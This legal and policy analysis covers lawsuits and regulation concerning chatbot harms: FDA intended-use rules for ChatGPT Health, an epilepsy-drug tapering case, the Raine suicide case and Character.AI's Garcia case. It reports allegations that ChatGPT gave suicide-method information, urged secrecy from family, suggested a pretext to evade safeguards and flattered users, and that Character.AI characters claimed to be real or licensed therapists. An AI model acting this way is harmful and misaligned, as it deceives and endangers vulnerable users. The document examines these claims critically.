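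When many people use a product in a certain way, that use is predictable, but it isn't necessarily what the product is for. Many people stand on office chairs to change light bulbs, even though the chairs are made for sitting. A manufacturer that added a non-slip platform and advertised standing on the chair would have a much weaker case that it was only for sitting.

OpenAI has made a large part of ChatGPT's health traffic an intended use. It built the connections to medical records, suggested questions to ask, and worked with more than 260 physicians to improve the answers. Asking ChatGPT to explain a test result is therefore not misuse. Asking it for a treatment plan can still be misuse, but OpenAI should expect such requests because it has invited people to talk about their health.

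Calling self-treatment misuse also does little to protect the patient. The terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product, direct users to exercise "independent professional judgment" about patients, according to Live Science. A nurse can reasonably be expected to do that, but an ordinary user usually asks a chatbot because they lack professional judgment.

### What US law infers from a company's knowledge

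In the United States, the FDA's authority over a product depends heavily on its intended use. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, so OpenAI's disclaimer matters for FDA regulation as well as for the company's liability to individual users.

But a disclaimer doesn't settle what a product's intended use is. The federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, set out in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Their advertising and other statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all be evidence of that intent. As under the EU AI Act, a company cannot advertise a use and then exclude it in the small print.

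Under the US rule, if a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, that knowledge can also be evidence that the firm intends the use. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, or exempted it from review, the firm is not considered to intend a new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use the device that way.

Under the exception, if a company learned that surgeons were also using its FDA-cleared hernia mesh in breast surgery, that knowledge alone would not make breast surgery an intended use. The FDA generally tries not to interfere with doctors' professional judgement, and a company cannot control what doctors do.

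The exception seems to give OpenAI little protection. Most people who ask ChatGPT about their health are not health care providers, and OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as an FDA-authorised device. The FDA confirmed in a footnote to its explanation of the rule (Federal Register, 2021) that the exception covers only products with at least one lawful medical use.

Without the exception, a firm's knowledge of a use is one piece of evidence among others, so it doesn't follow that 300 million users a week make ChatGPT a medical device. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, an older version of the rule went further and required a manufacturer that knew about other uses to provide adequate labelling for them. This seemed to make firms responsible for any use they heard about. The FDA first proposed removing that sentence in 2015 and removed it in 2021.

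Some companies wanted the FDA to go further and consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, because sellers could then escape regulation by leaving the claims out. It cited a string of cases in which courts had looked past the label:

- Sellers of a cocaine substitute called it "incense" and marked it "not for drug use". The court still treated it as a drug.
- A group sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. They had no labels at all, and the judge thought this might strengthen the evidence against them.
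- A website called bongmart.com sold laughing-gas cartridges marked "For Food Use Only". The government planned to prove that the seller knew people commonly used the gas to get high and that his customers did so.

The last example is the closest to ChatGPT, because the gas has an ordinary use in whipped cream. But those sellers were hiding what they were selling, whereas OpenAI publishes its health figures and its warnings are not obviously a pretence. ChatGPT also has far more ordinary uses than a gas cartridge.

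What OpenAI has built and advertised since January 2026 is better evidence of intent. Even so, ChatGPT Health might not be a medical device, because not all health software meets the legal definition. Explaining a doctor's note or suggesting a walk after dinner is very different from choosing a drug.

If regulators treated safety features as proof of a medical purpose, companies would have a reason to leave them out. OpenAI, for example, says it has trained its models to recognise when someone may need urgent care. A regulator could take this as a sign that OpenAI expects people to use ChatGPT for triage, which it surely does. It would be better for the FDA to give weight to design features that attract medical use and little or none to those that only make that use safer.

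### The FDA's position on chatbots

The FDA has so far moved towards lighter regulation of consumer health software. It revised its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The agency kept its policy of not regulating low-risk "general wellness" products as medical devices, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

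The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI, and they found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), Makary announced at the same time that the FDA was working on a new framework for AI.

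A wellness policy suits a chatbot that suggests bedtimes and walking routes, but it fits less well when the same chatbot answers a question about chest pain. The company could describe the product as low-risk based on its typical conversations, even though nearly all the danger comes from a few unusual ones.

On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework has two axes: how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition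 of a device.

Both axes are hard to apply to ChatGPT. It doesn't prescribe or administer anything, so it seems to act with little independence. But if a patient follows its advice without seeing a doctor, nobody with medical training checks it first. The consequences of an error also vary from message to message, so a single rating for the whole product would be wrong for most of its conversations. The FDA could instead rate particular kinds of request, such as questions about changing prescribed drugs.

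The paper only asks for feedback and does not change any company's duties. By early November, patients, health care providers and device companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

### A lawsuit over an epilepsy drug

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

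Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If their account is right, the conversation involved a schedule for reducing one patient's dose of one drug. Such a schedule is treatment, and a model can recognise it as such from the request, whereas the bromide conversation involved a list of chemicals that can replace chloride, which has innocent uses.

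OpenAI could reply that such a use broke its terms, an argument it has made in a case about a suicide. But a rule against tailored medical advice doesn't protect a patient if the product supplies the advice when asked. Device makers would class the rule as safety information, which ranks below protective measures such as a model declining to write the schedule. A request for the schedule would also be much easier to detect than a recruiter's wish to rank CVs.

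In a similar Florida case, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lungs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*. Another family blames ChatGPT's advice for a son's accidental overdose. A statement in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* accuses OpenAI of knowing that people used ChatGPT as "a de facto medical triage system" and calls for the company to suspend ChatGPT Health until rigorous tests show it is safe.

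OpenAI's figures make it hard for the company to deny that it generally knew people were asking health questions. The plaintiffs will still have to show what the chatbot told each person, that the advice was defective and that it caused the harm. A patient may already have been planning to stop a drug when they asked the chatbot, or may have followed other advice as well.

### The cost of refusing to answer

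OpenAI could try to avoid these risks by refusing all health questions, but that would harm some users too. A person who cannot afford a doctor, or who wakes at night with a strange pain, may have nobody else to ask. If the chatbot only replies "I can't discuss health", the person in pain might wait until morning when they should call an ambulance.

The size of this harm is uncertain. Demand is high, at 300 million people a week, but it is not known how many of them are better off for having asked. The psychiatric tests give some support for answering, because both OpenAI models recognised every emergency in them. A blanket refusal would lose that ability. Sending everyone to hospital would still get the emergencies there, but it would also cause many needless journeys and a good deal of crowding.

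At this scale, if one user in a million received seriously dangerous advice in a given week, that would be about 300 people. OpenAI would have to weigh the danger to them against the benefit to everyone who got useful help, including those who saw a doctor on the chatbot's advice.

Refusing health questions would also miss some of the danger. A filter for such questions might easily have let through "What can chloride be replaced with?", which looks like a chemistry homework question. To catch it, OpenAI would have to block many chemistry questions as well, or train the model to ask why the user wants to know.

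A chatbot that receives a request like the one in the epilepsy case has options besides writing the schedule or ending the conversation. It could decline to set any doses, warn that stopping the drug can cause dangerous seizures, and ask why the patient wants to stop. If the reason is side effects, it could help the patient describe them to the prescribing doctor. If the patient has run out of tablets, it could tell them to call a pharmacist or an urgent-care line that day.

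## ChatGPT, suicide and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In its answer to the court, OpenAI blamed "unforeseeable use", among other things, so the case directly raises the question of what the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has to foresee.

### What Adam's parents allege

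Matthew and Maria Raine filed their *Complaint* (2025) against several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Two of their seven claims are for strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Two more are for negligence. In each pair, one claim concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn. Of the remaining three, one is for wrongful death, one is for unfair business practices, and one is for harms their son Adam could have sued over if he had lived.

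The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, gives their account in more detail. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety, the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and thoughts of suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated these thoughts, later gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it urged him to keep his plans from his family.

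They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". GPT-4o, the model he used, remembered personal details, imitated human empathy and tended to agree with its users. The Raines also allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its rules on suicide:

- When ChatGPT first came out in 2022, it refused outright to discuss self-harm.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.
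- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and asked the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

According to the Raines, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. Their original complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

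### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. To the extent that anyone could identify a cause, it pointed to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argued that Adam had worked around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

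Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. They said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and had written that people around him ignored his repeated requests for help.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected in particular to the argument that Adam had broken the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

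In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to publish.

The two accounts are surprisingly compatible. Over thousands of messages, a chatbot could refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still give harmful replies in between. A jury would have to decide how much the referrals count if the rest of the conversation undermined them.

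### Where the case stands

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court joined *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI from around California. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, which numbered 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the total could reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. No court seems to have ruled on the misuse defence by early December.

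### What OpenAI would have to prove

Manufacturers have long had to allow for some misuse under American product law. A company that sells screwdrivers, for example, has to take into account that people open paint tins with them. Under one of California's tests for defective design, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in "an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner".

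Number 1245 of the state's standard jury instructions sets out the defence of misuse. The maker must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that the jury should therefore treat it as the only cause of the harm. The notes to instruction 1201, on manufacturing defects, describe the defence in similar terms. If misuse was one cause among several, the jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame, but the maker is still liable for the rest.

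This is a hard test for OpenAI to pass. A teenager who confides suicidal thoughts to a friendly chatbot is doing something sad but ordinary. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it described Adam's conduct more narrowly, as that of a user who disregarded more than 100 referrals and got around the safeguards over several months. But almost any event looks extraordinary when described in enough detail, and California courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of event, not the exact sequence.

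It is also doubtful that much of the conversation was misuse. If OpenAI did instruct its model to let suicidal users feel heard, the company had provided for users talking to ChatGPT about suicide. But its rules excluded asking about methods, so the defence fits Adam's questions about methods much better than his other messages about suicide.

The terms of use do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's usage policies effective 29 October 2025 ban the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, but Adam had died six months earlier, so the court will have to consult the older terms. Like OpenAI's rules on medical advice, such a ban suggests that the company expected this use, and it does little to protect a person in a suicidal crisis.

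### Whether ChatGPT is a product

This matters most if ChatGPT counts as a product. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The law firm Tyson & Mendes thought *Raine* was the first case to test whether someone can sue over a generative AI chatbot as they would over a consumer product that injured them. A federal judge in Florida had already let product claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a different chatbot, but that decision does not bind California's courts.

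California's product liability doctrine has traditionally covered tangible goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that the courts should extend it to the features of social media platforms. The article also describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. Negligence applies to services as well as products, so even if OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is not a product, it would still have to defend the care it took in designing ChatGPT. Foreseeability is central to negligence too.

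OpenAI probably cannot rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). ChatGPT writes its own replies, so they are hard to describe as somebody else's content.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A similar case in Europe would face fewer of these doubts. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software as a product. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". A recital explains that this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances" and gives the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example.

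On that wording, a European court would probably count a teenager's conversations about suicide as foreseeable use, whether or not it called them misuse. The directive forbids the company from using its terms to exclude liability, but the company could still ask the court to reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault. In a technically very complex case, the court may also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

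The harder question in Europe may be what was defective. Under another recital, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply is information, like a bad paragraph in a medical handbook. Claims like the Raines' partly avoid this problem because they also concern how the software behaves. A memory that stores a user's private fears, or a rule against ending the conversation, is part of the product's design whatever the replies contain.

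The directive has no bearing on *Raine* and applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. ChatGPT will probably not stay exempt for long, because a software update that substantially modifies a product can make it count as a new one.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

Some of the evidence on foreseeability dates from before Adam's death and some from after it, and a court should not assume that OpenAI already knew in April what it announced in October 2025.

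| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI tells ChatGPT how to respond to users who discuss suicide (alleged) |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o discusses emotional reliance on the model |
| Up to April 2025 | OpenAI's software flags hundreds of Adam's messages (alleged) |
| **11 April 2025** | **Adam dies** |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o and withdraws it within days |
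| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning |

In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figure could change as its methods improved. The estimate does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed.

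OpenAI published the estimate more than six months after Adam's death, so it cannot prove what the company knew about users like him at the time. But the behaviour can hardly have been new. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, judging by figures that the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the San Francisco Superior Court. If the share was the same then, about 750,000 people a week were having such conversations around the time Adam died. OpenAI could have made a rough guess without any measurements. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and a company with hundreds of millions of users must expect many such people among them.

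The statement about long conversations bears more closely on how Adam used ChatGPT. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. The company said it had "learned over time" that this could happen, which suggests it knew before August but doesn't establish whether it knew before April. Internal test results and emails could show whether it did, and the plaintiffs will presumably ask for them.

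This weakness also complicates the argument that Adam misused the product. A chatbot with a memory and a warm manner encourages long conversations. If the safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, a user can get past them just by continuing to talk, without intending to.

#### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Users soon found that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

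Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to approve a launch was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

Adam died two weeks before this update, so it cannot have influenced his conversations. The Raines' complaint is about the model OpenAI launched in May 2024, which they say was already too sycophantic. The episode is therefore better evidence about the company's testing than about the cause of Adam's death. It shows that OpenAI had no adequate check for a fault that could endanger vulnerable users, and that it trusted favourable ratings over its testers' unease.

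OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This helps its defence, because a jury might accept that the scale of such use surprised the company. But the alleged instruction of May 2024 is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had not foreseen the use at all, since a company has no reason to write a rule for conversations it does not expect. The safety report of August 2024 also suggests that OpenAI foresaw the use, because it warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact as a result.

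If the allegations are true, the evidence from before April 2025 is therefore enough to show that "highly extraordinary" is a poor description of a suicidal teenager confiding in ChatGPT. It is less clear that OpenAI knew how badly its safeguards could fail over several months.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

OpenAI has better arguments on causation. It says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and people with such a history are at higher risk whatever software they use. ChatGPT also has so many users that some will die by suicide after talking to it, even if it never does anything wrong. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week, and we could infer very little about why any one of them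 died from the fact that they had used ChatGPT.

The same calculation makes it harder to claim that nobody could foresee the danger. If a company uses these numbers to argue that deaths among its users are inevitable, it has also shown that it should have planned for users at risk.

California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so the Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. A person can be at risk for years and still die because of what someone told them in their last weeks. The content and timing of the messages would matter a good deal, which is why both sides care so much about the transcripts.

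California law poses particular obstacles to cases about suicide. In negligence cases, courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation unless the defendant's conduct produced an uncontrollable impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot should not have a heavier duty than a pastor. The Raines could answer that the pastors were accused of failing to get the man proper help, whereas ChatGPT is accused of actively assisting a suicide.

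A newer case in the group would test causation differently. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026, as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone of his character was going to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). If these accounts are right, OpenAI could not point to an earlier illness. It would also struggle to call the use unforeseeable, because by then it had published its own estimate and faced several lawsuits.

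### Users who get around the safeguards

OpenAI says that Adam worked around its protections. According to news reports on the complaint, he sometimes gave a harmless-sounding reason for his questions, but ChatGPT had suggested the pretext.

If a user invents an elaborate disguise for a question, the company can fairly argue that it did what it reasonably could. No filter stops everybody, and companies held liable for every successful trick would have little reason to invest in safeguards. A simple excuse is easier to foresee, because people have always given false reasons for embarrassing questions. In their rules on AI-made sexual images, EU lawmakers already count predictable ways around a product's safeguards as foreseeable misuse.

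The excuse should also carry less weight in a product that retains users' earlier messages. A pharmacist who had heard a customer talk about suicide would not accept a cheerful explanation the next day. ChatGPT allegedly had months of Adam's messages, and OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged hundreds of them. A model that assesses each request in light of the whole conversation would be much harder to mislead in this way, though it would also have to track more closely what users reveal about themselves.

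### Help for people in distress

The simplest precaution would be to refuse all conversations about suicide, as the Raines say ChatGPT originally did. The family presents the May 2024 change as a way to keep users engaged. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a frightened person feeling rejected in a crisis.

Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author of a study on how chatbots answer questions about suicide, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by giving only a hotline number. A doctor has a responsibility to do more, and in an emergency can have a patient held for their own safety. The study tested single questions rather than conversations with several turns, so it could not have detected the weakness that OpenAI later described.

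Keeping the conversation going may therefore be right, but only if the model stays safe throughout. Listening to someone does not require telling them about suicide methods or agreeing that their family should not know. The alleged instructions asked for both sympathy and caution, and the Raines call them contradictory. Trained crisis-line volunteers combine the two, so the aim was reasonable. But OpenAI needed evidence that its model could do the same for months, not just for a few messages.

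### Privacy and false alarms

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or had a human review them. Either would require the company to monitor private messages, and some users already object to the monitoring it does. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. People might also say less about their problems if they expected a stranger to read their conversations.

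Accuracy is also a problem at this scale. Suppose OpenAI's software could recognise 90% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 8 million who were not at risk, so only about one alert in eight would be right. If OpenAI called the police or a parent after every alert, it would frighten many families and might put some users in danger.

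This is a good reason not to call the police over a single message, but a much weaker reason to do nothing, because milder measures do little harm when the software is wrong. Most people wrongly flagged as suicidal would not mind if ChatGPT declined to discuss methods and gently asked how they were. Repeated alerts are also more reliable than single ones. Hundreds of flagged messages from one teenager over several months, which is what the Raines allege, would have justified a stronger response, such as a review by a trained person.

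### Later safety changes

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if a teenager seems to be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), it promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. It had also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which would address the gap it had acknowledged in August 2025.

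In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of hard cases, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, on tests it had made deliberately challenging.

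These are substantial improvements, but the figures measure how closely the answers followed OpenAI's own guidelines, not whether fewer people came to harm. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so even the experts had no settled standard. A 9% failure rate on hard cases still matters for a product with over a million users in crisis each week, although most of their conversations are presumably easier than those in the test.

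The improvements could hurt OpenAI in court because they suggest that a safer design was possible. California's rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make fixes. But the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases, which is another reason it matters whether ChatGPT is a product. The Raines would still have to show that OpenAI could have made the changes before April 2025, and GPT-5 was not released until that August.

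### The attorneys general's lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and large parts of their text. The Florida Attorney General's Office had brought the first such suit in June, under the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices and common law.

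The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe, especially for children, when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice like that alleged in the epilepsy case, and supporting users' delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states argue that warnings from whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI should have made the company aware of the dangers. They allege that it still released one model after another without enough safety testing. They also point out that some safeguards are easy to circumvent, and they describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as deliberate ways to make users dependent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

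The claims about what OpenAI knew are still allegations, and an employee's warning does not prove that the company's leaders accepted it. But the states are suing for deception, which makes the misuse defence less useful, because a deception claim depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for a 13-year-old without good grounds, it could lose these cases even if a jury in San Francisco decided that nobody could have foreseen how Adam would use it.

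## Children and role-play on Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI "characters", such as a fantasy heroine, a celebrity or a job interviewer. People mostly use it for company or a story, so its purpose is much clearer than ChatGPT's. But a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, raises the question of which users the company should have expected. It is also hard to attribute the alleged harm to misuse, because Sewell seems to have used the product much as its designers intended.

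### What the company offered

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI about a year later. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the complaint by Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia. According to the complaint, users could talk to ready-made characters, create their own by writing a name and a description, and invent a persona for themselves. The characters allegedly stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and showed the dots that messaging apps display while someone is typing, and many insisted they were real people when asked.

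The company marketed the app as "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The basic version was free, and a premium version cost $9.99 a month. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), notes that the characters included children's cartoon figures, and others that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

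### What Sewell's mother alleged

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023. He mainly role-played with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. One character told him she loved him and asked him to stay faithful to her. He also talked to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy).

Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He left his school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it a few days later, exchanged affectionate messages with the character and died by suicide soon afterwards.

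Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October. No court has tested her account. The judge accepted it as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead, as is normal at that stage.

### Which users to expect

A use specification for Character.AI in 2023 would have had to list teenagers among the users. The app's own age rating was 12 and up, so a 14-year-old was an intended user.

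Ten-year-olds were below Character.AI's age rating, but a company offering cartoon characters should expect some to use the service anyway. In November 2025, the company stopped offering open-ended chat to anyone under 18, which excluded younger teenagers from it as well. A use specification should still include them, because a ban doesn't make the characters less attractive to them.

Many children used Character.AI. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held the chats of 2.1 million minors. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a group of US states put its users at more than 20 million a month. These figures don't show what share of users were minors, since the company may have collected the chats over several years, but two million children are too many to dismiss as a few exceptions.

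The specification should also include people of any age who look for a therapist character, because they are more likely than most to be in distress. Garcia alleged that characters presented as mental health professionals were among those the service recommended most often.

### Attachment is close to the purpose

Under the device makers' scheme, most of what Sewell did was correct use. He acted out stories with characters that seemed alive, as the product let people do. He made no error in operating it, and his role-play was not abnormal use, because the company controlled how its characters behaved.

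Misuse depends on how somebody uses a product, not on how it turns out. A sunbed can burn a customer who follows the instructions exactly, and that customer has not misused it. The company surely did not want a child to come to harm, and it could say that it intended entertainment rather than dependence. But if a company designs characters to feel alive and to remember a user's affection, strong attachment is a likely result of using them as intended.

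The therapist character is a less clear case. The company might argue that the character was obviously fiction, and that a user who wanted real treatment was using it for something other than its purpose. The court noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the character was licensed. Even so, labeling a therapist character "licensed" encourages teenagers to believe that it is.

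Classing attachment as misuse would also suggest the wrong remedy, because it implies that the user should behave differently. A device maker would instead write a hazard-related use scenario. In this case, a lonely 14-year-old talks to the same romantic character every night for months and mentions feeling worthless, and the character answers as a lover would in the story. The safest design would not offer romantic role-play to minors. As protective measures, the company could limit hours of use and make characters drop their role when a user seems to be in trouble. A disclaimer that characters are fictional would only be safety information, and a character that insists it is real contradicts that disclaimer.

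Characters would not always drop the role at the right time. People in *Game of Thrones* stories often threaten and mourn each other, so a filter that reacted to every mention of death would interrupt many harmless scenes. It could also miss real danger. The last exchange quoted in Garcia's complaint reads like an ordinary love scene, but Sewell had earlier told the same character that he felt meaningless. A system that took previous conversations into account might have detected this.

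### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The alleged conduct did not meet Florida's demanding standard for outrageousness and was directed at Sewell, not his mother. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment could proceed. Google also remained a defendant, partly because it had allegedly supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs.

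#### Why the app could be a product

The company argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts have mostly applied product liability law to physical objects such as cars and chairs, and courts in general do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product in a case alleging that the app distracted a driver, who then hit somebody. That claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

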